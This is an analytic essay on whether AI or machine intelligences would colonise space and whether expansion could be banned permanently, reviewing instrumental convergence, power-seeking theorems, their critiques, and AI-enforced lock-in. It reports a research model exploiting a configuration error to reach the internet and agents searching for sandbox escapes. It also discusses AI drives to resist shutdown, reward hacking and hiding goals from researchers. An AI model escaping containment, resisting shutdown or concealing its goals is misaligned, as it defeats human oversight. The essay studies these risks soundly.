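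Both cases also concern people. Robots kept travelling to the Moon and planets after 1972, partly because they were cheaper than astronauts. They don't need the air, farmland and artificial gravity that O'Neill had to provide. So the history of spaceflight is more discouraging for human colonists than for machines. Still, machines have gone only where somebody wanted data or a service. Only five probes have gone fast enough to escape the solar system. NASA sent all five to study the outer planets or Pluto, and aimed none at another star.

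### The pauses in AI training in 2026

Advanced AI promises the quick, large advantages that Barnett and colleagues think make restraint impossible, but in 2026 two of its leading developers held back some of their own work. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI used AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments. They found several, and the company made repairs. It also barred internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

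Anthropic's delay is longer, and was still under way in early December. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November and said no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

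*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. A critic in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only the company knows its original schedule, and that it released new versions of two models on 9 November. The critic accepts that something in the schedule changed. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

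These pauses are evidence that companies can sometimes slow down despite competition, but they are hardly evidence against Barnett and colleagues, who accept that people can delay a technology. Neither company proposes to give up advanced AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than any American lead over China.

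Anthropic would provide much better evidence of restraint if it extended its delay after a rival overtook it. Giving up the technology would require every developer able to build it, present or future, to stop and never start again.

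## Whether machine intelligences would want to expand

A machine intelligence that could launch its own probes would act on its own goals, and nobody knows what those would be. People who expect it to expand anyway argue that matter and energy help with almost any goal, so machines with very different goals would all want more of both. They don't usually assume that it would enjoy exploration or conquest.

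### Why different goals need the same resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. For example, a robot whose only goal was to win at chess would play better with more computing power, so it would have a reason to acquire computers and the energy to run them. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't win games while off. Omohundro also expects such systems to improve themselves and protect their goals from change.

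Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, a thesis he calls *instrumental convergence*. He thinks the word "drive" wrongly suggests an urge. Most people, he points out, have good reason to fill in a tax return whatever else they want from life, but nobody has a drive to do it. He pairs this thesis with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. A superintelligence might therefore care only about calculating the digits of pi and still want a great deal of matter and energy.

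Bostrom applies this to space. With mature technology, an agent could turn raw matter into computers, backups, defences or living things. If nobody else lives in the observable universe, one successful self-replicating probe could eventually bring the agent much of it, so even resources of slight value would be worth the effort. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend the planet and to work out how to run it better. He concludes that an extremely wide range of goals would lead a superintelligent singleton to send out probes in all directions.

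He limits this conclusion to agents without serious rivals, because he says competition would complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. He also says a singleton might not develop a technology because it has no use for it, has promised not to develop it, or fears that it would help rebels. The last reason applies particularly to interstellar probes, which would give possible rebels a base beyond the singleton's reach.

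### Olson's account of motives

The physicist S. Jay Olson models the spread of life through the universe as much like the growth of bubbles in boiling water. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) considers civilisations that expand almost as fast as their spacecraft can travel, and that do so to carry out some enormous project rather than to escape a crowded planet. Olson argues that once a civilisation has reached the limits of technology at home, it can increase its capabilities only by using more resources. His speculative examples include a brain on the scale of a billion light-years. He thinks it unlikely that an advanced intelligence would expand this way just to fill Earth-like planets with improved humans.

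Such a civilisation would have a reason to hurry if its projects needed more than one cluster of galaxies, because the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually cut clusters off from one another. That reason would not apply if its plans were limited to the Milky Way.

Olson also describes how expansion could happen by accident. Somebody switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" and inadequate safeguards, and the AI finds no reason to stop at the edge of its planet, solar system or galaxy. This works only if the AI can always make further progress toward the goal, as it could if "performance" meant the number of calculations it completes. If "performance" meant the reading on a counter with a fixed maximum, the AI might simply set the counter to the maximum, and its only remaining task would be to guard it.

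Olson allows that most advanced civilisations may stay home despite these reasons to expand, and his model fits what astronomers see only if aggressive expansion is rare. His account therefore gives good reasons why some agents somewhere would expand, but it leaves open whether machines from Earth would be among them.

### Three agents with a probe ready to launch

Suppose three equally capable machine intelligences each control a solar system and can launch one self-replicating probe.

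The maximiser wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one as much as the last. Its expected gain from launching is

*pN* − *c*

where *p* is the chance that the probe succeeds, *N* is the number of star systems its descendants would reach, and *c* is the cost of the launch. It measures all its gains and costs in star systems' worth of paperclips. If the probe has one chance in a million of settling a billion systems, *pN* is 1,000, while the launch costs far less than one. The maximiser would launch, and it would still launch if the odds were a hundred times worse.

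In Bostrom's example, the satisfied agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and has already made them. More stars can't give it more of what it wants, but Bostrom points out that it might keep using resources to check that it really had made 32. However, the benefit of checking shrinks quickly. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, ten checks reduce the chance of a mistake to at most one in ten billion, and the agent can do all of them at home. If there were even a one-in-a-billion chance that the probe's descendants would come back with altered goals and destroy the paperclips, launching it for further checks would do at least ten times as much harm as good.

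The satisfied agent would need a larger danger to justify leaving, such as a likely attack. If it wanted the paperclips to last forever, the death of its star would eventually give it a reason to leave, but it could move to another star without filling the galaxy.

The impatient agent is like the maximiser except that it discounts the future at 10% a year, so each year of waiting divides a thing's value by 1.1. Waiting 1,000 years divides it by about 2 × 10^41. The combined output of 100 billion stars like the Sun, starting 1,000 years from now, would be worth less to this agent than a thousandth of a watt today. It would mine the asteroids, because a five-year wait removes only 38% of the value, but it wouldn't launch a thousand-year voyage.

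Bostrom argues that discounting wouldn't halt an expansion. It reduces the present cost of a probe launched 100 million years from now and the present value of whatever that probe would gain by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays constant. But that ratio also depends on the discount for the length of the voyage. If that discount is large enough that the first voyage isn't worthwhile, no later voyage of the same length would be worthwhile either.

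Shorter voyages could still be worthwhile. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a 100-year wait reduces the value of a star by a factor of about 14,000, but a star produces thousands of trillions of times as much power as Forward's 65-gigawatt launch laser. The impatient agent might therefore spread through the galaxy in short hops. At 50% a year, the star would be worth only about one gigawatt after the same wait, and the agent would probably stay home. At 0.1% a year, the star would keep 37% of its value after 1,000 years. So impatience prevents expansion only if it is extreme or the stars are very far apart.

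### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Three invented agents can't show what goals in general would favour. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tackled that question mathematically. They use a *Markov decision process*, a model with a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. An *optimal policy* chooses the actions that bring the greatest total reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

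Power(*s*) = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the greatest total reward an agent can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there already. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over it. The number *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. The average runs over a range of possible reward functions, so a powerful state is one from which an agent could do well at many different goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

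Turner and colleagues prove that one action tends to be a better choice than another if it leaves open all the same possibilities, apart from a relabelling of the states, and some additional ones. For example, suppose a very patient agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and stay in the one it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three possible endings. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and a state in the room gets it in the other four. Staying on is therefore the better choice for twice as many reward functions as shutdown. If the room had 99 states, shutdown would be the better choice for only 1% of them.

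The proof applies to agents that behave optimally in environments with the right symmetry. "Most" refers to the ways of rearranging rewards among states, not to the AI systems that companies build. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real systems might seek power, and they leave the extension to learned behaviour for later work. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), takes up that extension.

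It is also unclear whether the theorems support launching a probe. An agent that waits can still launch later, but one that has released a self-replicating probe may never be able to call it back. The best way to keep options open might be to develop the ability to expand and not use it yet. Waiting also has drawbacks, since distant galaxies become unreachable over time and rivals may expand first. Still, the theorems give a better reason to expect machines to want the ability to expand than to use it.

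### Gallow's objection

Bostrom argues that because resources would be useful, an intelligent agent would probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow rejects this inference. He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he would rather keep the time it would take. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

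Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. Each way the world could turn out gets its own degree of desirability, independent of the others. If Sia has two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring her more resources. But with more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds some biases. Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, and in many cases she tends to keep her current desires. She also favours choices that lead to further choices. Suppose each day she can take a prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If she is equally likely to prefer any of 100 plans, and only one takes the first prize, there is a 99% chance that she waits.

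Preferring further choices is different from preferring survival or resources. Gallow shows that it could lead Sia to play Russian roulette, if surviving each round gave her another choice. These biases don't clearly favour interstellar expansion either. Colonies would create many new decisions, but Sia would be too far away to make most of them, and sending copies of herself to unknown places could leave much to chance.

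The best reply is that Sia's desires are too random to be a good model of a machine that anybody would build. She might love a world with 1,000 paperclips, hate one with 1,001 and love one with 1,002, so extra metal is of little use to her. But people usually want machines to produce more of something, such as profits or mathematical proofs, and extra energy and computing power generally help with that.

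This reply is convincing, but it makes the case for expansion depend on the kinds of goals people give machines, so the case no longer covers all possible goals.

Gallow suspects that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. He assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and ends by calling for empirical work on what future systems will want.

### Thorstad's objections

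Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help him do many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise want more power and still refuse to harm humanity to get it.

This objection is stronger against the idea that AI will take over the Earth than against the idea that it will expand into space. Unlike robbing a bank, mining a lifeless asteroid around another star might hurt nobody, and a machine with excellent morals might do it because people asked it to. It would refuse on moral grounds only if it objected to using empty star systems, or shared Torres's and Deudney's fears about what expansion would lead to.

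Thorstad also objects that the theorems mainly concern shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would go on to gather resources at others' expense. He then imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give engineers an easy way to make AI safe. A clever agent might instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. The same problem arises in space, where a million barren star systems could count as a million options or as one option repeated a million times, depending on what the agent cares about.

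Thorstad's other criticism is that rearranging an agent's values says little about how that agent will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. That doesn't mean he was ever likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, just as training doesn't assign an AI's goals at random.

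Defenders can answer that training still leaves several goals possible. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. In a forum exchange, Elstner accepts that Turner's theorems are about a whole collection of possible agents, but thinks follow-up work by Victoria Krakovna applies more directly to particular trained agents. Her approach considers only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. That is a better set to count, but the result still depends on how likely training is to produce each goal.

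Thorstad replies that the worst examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the problem, but an answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what a system would do with real tools.

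Agents sometimes exploit flaws in how they are scored. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. This shows that an agent can pursue a narrow task by means nobody intended, but it isn't evidence of an open-ended drive to expand.

### The goals that people will actually build

Even if most possible goals favour expansion, the goals that people build into machines might not. If 99% of possible goals favoured expansion but developers reliably chose from the other 1%, their machines would not expand. If only 1% favoured it, a company might still choose one of those because it wanted a machine that never stopped increasing its profits. The share of possible goals that favour expansion matters most if developers have little control over which goals their systems end up with.

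Experiments could provide some evidence about whether machine intelligences would want to expand. Researchers could give agents a limited task, leave spare money and computing power within reach, and see whether they reliably stop when they finish, like the satisfied agent, or keep accumulating resources, like the maximiser. They could also offer agents choices between small results now and larger ones much later, to estimate how heavily they discount the future. Most current training tasks end within hours or days, so they may reveal little about how a system would value something a thousand years away.

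It would also help to know whether an agent's goals stay the same when it has far more freedom than it had in training. The agent's own statements can't settle this, because an agent with unwelcome goals would have a reason to hide them. Researchers would need to examine its internal workings, and Thorstad notes that even current systems remain difficult to interpret. The tasks customers give machines also matter, because a machine that answers questions has less use for another star's resources than one told to make a company as valuable as possible.

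All this evidence would concern early machines, and selection at the frontier could later favour more expansive goals. Rare exceptions matter more than typical behaviour, since one launch might be enough. If 1,000 independent tests found no agent that kept accumulating resources, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 in a million agents. The tests would also have to predict what an agent would do when it could actually launch a probe, a situation that is hard to imitate in a laboratory.

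## Whether expansion could be prevented for good

A ban on interstellar probes would have to stop everyone able to build one, because a launch can be almost certain even if each group is very unlikely to attempt it. Suppose 1,000 groups could each launch a self-replicating probe, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any century. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them launches in a given century is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one launch is therefore about 63% in one century and more than 99.99% over ten.

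One launch might then be enough, because the probe's copies would continue the expansion. In *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan–Tipler debate*, Ellery says that whoever colonises the galaxy would have to pay for only one or two probes. This is the non-exclusivity objection applied to groups within one civilisation.

The 63% depends on the groups deciding independently. Suppose instead that one authority enforces a ban, with a 1% chance each century that its control fails. When it fails, each group has a 10% chance of launching that century. Each group's average chance is still 0.1% a century, but the chance of at least one launch in any given century is now only about 1%, because launches happen only when control fails. Doubling the number of groups would barely change this. The risk now depends mainly on how long the authority keeps control, and over 100 centuries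 it has a 63% chance of losing it at least once.

A single launch might also fail to start a lasting expansion, though several launches would probably be enough. If each colony has a 60% chance of founding two more and a 40% chance of founding none, it founds 1.2 on average. That is enough for expansion to continue, but a line that starts with one colony still dies out two times in three, because a few early failures can end it. With ten separate launches, the chance that every line dies out is less than 2%.

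Ellery also proposes a cap on how many times a probe's descendants can copy themselves, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, but a group that wanted to fill the galaxy would leave the cap out.

### Three ways to stop competition

According to Assadi, a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage could each in principle stop competitive pressure from determining the future.

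He starts from Max Weber's definition of a state as the body with a monopoly on legitimate force, and extends it to all of human civilisation, including any part in space. Existing global bodies fall well short of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it can't use force to stop the work. But a world government might come from somewhere unexpected. In 600 AD, anyone wondering whether one state would unite the Middle East and North Africa would have looked at the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

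Bostrom's singleton is a broader idea than a world government. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a single AI system, or even a set of global norms that include effective means of enforcement.

Under strong multilateral coordination, independent actors restrain themselves by agreement. The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, managed this in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for starting positions. Each fisher then moved along one spot a day. The fishers policed the system themselves.

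An agreement not to launch interstellar probes would be much harder to maintain, because it might not survive a single violation. A fisher who took someone else's spot did a day's damage, and the others were there to see it. The agreement to stop making ozone-destroying chemicals has also survived some cheating. In 2019 scientists traced new emissions of a banned chemical to eastern China, but the ozone layer is still recovering.

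Assadi suggests several ways technology could make agreements more reliable. Countries could put large sums in escrow and lose the money if they cheated. This would work poorly for probes, because a group that valued the galaxy more than its deposit would launch anyway, and nobody could call the probe back. Rivals could also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement on all sides, but each side would have to trust that the others hadn't tampered with the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to hide sabotage in software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program could make an object containing very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead. A similar trick in a launch monitor could let one side's probe through.

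Some writers expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly, by showing each other their code and binding themselves to keep promises. Assadi isn't convinced, because if future systems resemble today's, their inner workings may be no clearer to them than our brains are to us. He also considers whether people's values might converge as they learn more. That would make an agreement much easier to keep, but those shared values might favour expansion.

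A strong defensive advantage lets a group ignore its competitors. The sea once protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands because farmers had no ships that could reach them. If space favours defence, as Hanson and Sandberg assume, a society could also stay at home safely, without pressure to expand. But the same advantage would make it harder to stop a group that wanted to expand, so it would do little to prevent expansion for good.

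### What Assadi's lower bound measures

Assadi thinks it is hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future, one shaped by competition into something almost no one would have chosen, if all three conditions were missing. If that is right, a person's probabilities for the conditions set a minimum for the probability of such a future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

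He doesn't put numbers on these, but if the three probabilities are 50%, 60% and 70%, their product is 21%. This is a lower bound because a world government might exist and still let competition continue. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the 21% falls to about 17%. To dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future, someone would have to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

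A world free of competition might still choose to expand, so the bound doesn't directly limit the chance of expansion. Suppose, for illustration, that the 21% is exact, that worlds driven by competition expand 90% of the time, and that the rest expand 60% of the time because the people or machines in charge want to. The total chance of expansion is then 66%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from worlds not driven by competition. Bostrom's argument that singletons with very different goals would send out probes makes this quite plausible. Ending competition would therefore prevent expansion only if whoever was left in charge also opposed it.

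### Why rulers might forbid departure

In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that central control and interstellar colonisation are at odds. Human organisations have grown in size and scope throughout history, so he thinks much stronger global governance is likely over the coming centuries. People would use it to manage economic competition, overpopulation and the drift of values away from their own. He expects artificial life to dominate within a few centuries and to evolve much faster than people do, which would worsen these problems and make people more dependent on government to control them.

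Independent colonies would threaten all of this. They could let their populations explode or their values change, and their industries might outcompete those at home. The colonies' independence would also lower the status of the central government's leaders.

Distance would make the colonies hard to govern, and giving colonists an equal say in central decisions would make those decisions much slower. One colony that escaped control and kept expanding could cancel out the rulers' success everywhere else. The danger grows with the number of colonies, the distance between them and the level of technology. Hanson concludes that rulers may be strongly tempted to ban colonisation beyond a manageable limit.

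The post also speculates that aliens behind some UFO sightings have enforced such a ban on themselves for millions of years. There is no good evidence of this, but Hanson says the same conflict would arise in our own future even if no such aliens exist.

His argument implies that rulers have a motive to prevent expansion, and similar motives have stopped expansion before. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias gives two examples. Imperial Rome stopped expanding because conquest produced rich, popular generals who threatened the emperor. Ming China built some of the largest fleets the world had seen, sent them as far as East Africa, and then stopped the voyages. But the Ming decision applied only to China. The last of the great voyages ended in 1433, and Portuguese traders reached the Chinese coast about eighty years later.

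Another reader points out that people escape even from North Korea, which restricts leaving more strictly than any other country. The comparison probably makes a ban on probes look harder to enforce than it would be. A refugee can cross a river on foot, but anyone leaving for another star would need mines, factories and a launch system, which are much easier to detect. However, a ban on probes might fail the first time somebody got away, whereas North Korea can lose thousands of people and remain intact.

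### How AI could keep a rule in force

A permanent ban would have to outlast the people who made it, and the record of past governments is not encouraging. Hitler's Reich, for example, was supposed to last a thousand years but lasted twelve. For a ban to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its chance of failing in any given century would have to average about one in 100,000. For it to have the same chance of lasting a billion years, that figure would have to be about one in 100 million.

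The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admits his discussion of this is "pretty hand-wavy" and cites only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. A singleton alone wouldn't be enough, since it could change its mind. *What is lock-in?* explains that Riedel's definition of lock-in requires an AI singleton whose values also stay the same.

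Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later worked out the argument in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that such AI could run an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not claim that anyone will do this.

The institution first has to preserve its goal. Writing is a limited way to do this, because nobody can ask the author of an ancient text about a new problem. An AI that understood a rule's purpose in detail could answer such questions, and engineers could protect it by keeping many copies. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong when the copies are compared, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 comparisons, and a majority of nine about once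 in 80 million. Storing the copies in different places would preserve the data if an earthquake or a meteor destroyed one site.

A perfectly copied AI could still change its values through experience, because it has to learn about the world to act in it. For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting fresh copies of the original AI, describing the situation to them in different ways, and having them discuss what to do. Less experienced copies could also supervise more experienced ones. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could prevent them from encountering it. In the extreme case, the institution could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

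A rule against launching probes would be easier to preserve than most goals, because it needs relatively little interpretation and a society could follow it without changing at all. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating.

The institution also has to defend itself. Most governments depend on soldiers and officials who might turn against them, but this one could give every essential job to a loyal AI and even assign an AI to watch each person. Eight A100 chips, which together might match the processing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion would cost roughly six times the world's economic output. If the price fell a hundredfold, watching everyone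 would cost about $7 trillion a year, or roughly 6% of output.

An authority that cared only about stopping probes could use far fewer resources by watching factories and launch sites. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might need to prevent only two things very reliably: extremely destructive weapons and unauthorised travel to parts of space it doesn't govern.

### What could still break it

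The scheme depends on solving the alignment problem, which nobody has yet done. Finnveden and colleagues think the version needed here is easier than usual, because a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods without worrying about competitors. But the institution would first have to become dominant. If people built powerful AI before solving the problem, misaligned machines might end up in charge, and they could then expand.

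Hacking is another danger, since one flaw in a highly centralised system could cause trouble everywhere. Using different systems in different places would limit the damage from each flaw, but it wouldn't help much with a ban on probes. Suppose any one design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If the same design guards every region, the ban has a 1% chance of failing. If 100 regions each use a different design, the chance that at least one is flawed is 63%, and one may be enough for the ban to fail. Having two independent designs watch every region would be better, because a probe could escape only if both were flawed, and the chance of that is 0.01%.

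Natural disasters are a smaller threat to such an institution, because it could keep copies of everything across the Earth and would not need sunlight to grow food. The brightening Sun would eventually force it to leave, but it could move to a few nearby stars, close enough for messages to take only a few years. A ban could allow this and still keep almost all of the galaxy empty.

Other civilisations are harder to plan for. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from grabby aliens in about a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, but they treat aliens as the main exception. Even if humanity's machines never colonised the universe, an alien civilisation's machines might.

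The institution might also decide that expanding was safer than forbidding expansion. Finnveden and colleagues note that unauthorised departures would probably stop being dangerous once the institution had sent out its own colonists and controlled all the space within reach. If error correction works as well as they expect, those colonists would keep the institution's goals. The technology that makes a permanent ban possible would therefore remove much of Hanson's reason for wanting one.

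Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes requiring every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI overseer, which would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony. The overseer would enforce a short list of rules and stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of the overseer on board. Forethought worries that, across billions of galaxies, even very unlikely disasters become almost certain to happen somewhere. For example, one colony might create enormous suffering or find a way to destroy the universe.

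This would avoid Hanson's problem of distance, because the enforcer travels with the colonists. But it would control expansion rather than prevent it, though it might delay the first launches while people settled the rules. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also suggests delaying widespread space settlement, in this case to keep options open. Keeping the galaxy empty would require an authority that kept refusing even after safe, controlled expansion became possible.

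### Whether time makes expansion certain

Some people argue that expansion must happen eventually because there is so much time for it. Suppose that in each century a civilisation has a 2% chance of starting an expansion, a 1% chance of going extinct along with its machines, and a 1% chance of adopting permanent restraint. Each outcome permanently rules out the other two. There is a 96% chance that none of them happens, in which case the civilisation faces the same chances in the next century.

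| Time | Still open | Expansion | Extinction or permanent restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| 1,000 years | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| 2,500 years | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| 10,000 years | 2% | 49% | 49% |

The eventual chance of expansion is 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 50%. Another billion years wouldn't raise it, because by then some permanent outcome, whether expansion or something else, will already have happened. Finnveden and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that societies will eventually stabilise some of their features. If there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, a society that lasts long enough will probably enter one.

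Someone who thinks expansion is inevitable can object that no restraint is permanent. Suppose restraint has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each century, and that when it ends, the civilisation faces the same chances as before. If nothing can destroy the civilisation during its restraint, the eventual chance of expansion rises to 67%, the same as if restraint had never been an option. Making restraint ten times as reliable would delay this result without changing it. If extinction during restraint is as likely as the restraint ending, that chance is 57%. The objection is therefore a good one if the chance of failure stays constant, but even then expansion isn't certain.

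The chance of failure might not stay constant. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could start with only enough stability to last a few decades, and then add more. Suppose a ban has a 10% chance of failing in its first 100 years, a 5% chance in the next 1,000 and a 2.5% chance in the next 10,000, with each later period again ten times as long and half as risky. The chance that it never fails is about 81%. A civilisation's chance of expanding could therefore keep falling even as probes became easier to build.

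But the ban would have to be extremely reliable in the later periods. The seventh lasts 100 million years, and the ban's chance of failing during it has to be about one in 640 million per century. Nobody could test a system for that long before relying on it. AI enforcement makes a permanent ban conceivable, so time alone does not guarantee expansion, but there is little evidence that anyone could make a ban this reliable.

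Whether expansion could be prevented also depends heavily on which comes first, institutions enforced by advanced AI or the widespread settlement of space. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists both among several events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely persistent effects. If the institutions come first, there may be time to impose a ban. If many independent groups launch in different directions first, Finnveden and colleagues would count that as a lock-in too, because global coordination might never again be possible. A ban would have to be in place before those launches and never lapse, because people who want to expand could try again whenever it did.

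## Whether anyone can forecast the far future

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can forecast history when it depends on future discoveries. Nearly every claim about expansion, including whether a ban on probes would last, depends partly on what people and machines learn over the next million years. If Popper was right, nobody can be confident that machines will fill the galaxy or that they will stay at home.

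### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the view that social science should predict the course of history by finding its laws or trends. Marxism was one of his main targets. The essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes the argument, which has five steps:

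1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no theory of history can predict events in the way that theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails, because it aims at exactly such a theory.

The first step is hard to dispute. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing faster than food supplies. Malthus relied on the science of his day and couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food.

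The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper's short defence of that step is that if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. He also offered a formal proof, which he credited partly to Alan Turing. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof is supposed to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. For example, a computer could try to predict its next result by working through every step of the calculation, but it would finish no sooner than the calculation itself.

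Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition, since "future knowledge" means things nobody knows yet. That definition doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge, or that people can't foresee roughly what it will be about. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make one. An astronomer can predict that a new telescope will find thousands of asteroids without knowing where any of them are.

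This objection refutes Popper's claim to have a logical proof, but his view remains a strong generalisation from experience. Past discoveries have often surprised everyone, and Mises Wire accepts that future ones probably will too.

### Paths and end states

Popper allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and ruled out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge could affect the outcome. His argument therefore counts heavily against forecasts of how events will unfold, such as who will launch the first probe and when. It doesn't rule out forecasting an end state that would come about whatever people learned. Similarly, almost anyone can predict that a world chess champion will beat a beginner, even though nobody can predict the moves.

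Popper's argument applies to expansion because future discoveries could change whether it happens. A good way of detecting hidden factories would make a ban easier to enforce, and a much cheaper way of launching probes would make it harder. People might also discover that distant colonies nearly always turn against their makers. Someone who thinks expansion is inevitable can reply that a discovery would have to change everybody's behaviour to prevent it. That is a good reply to a new moral argument, which some people would ignore, but not to a discovery that let one authority stop everyone else.

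*Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* defends Popper by distinguishing laws from trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 and that two moons of Uranus will collide in about a million years. Trends can stop, so extrapolating from a child's growth in her first two years would not give her height at fifty. Max Daniel, a researcher whom the essay criticises, replies that forecasts of the climate in 2100 also depend on what people will learn and do, and that forecasts about AI differ only in degree.

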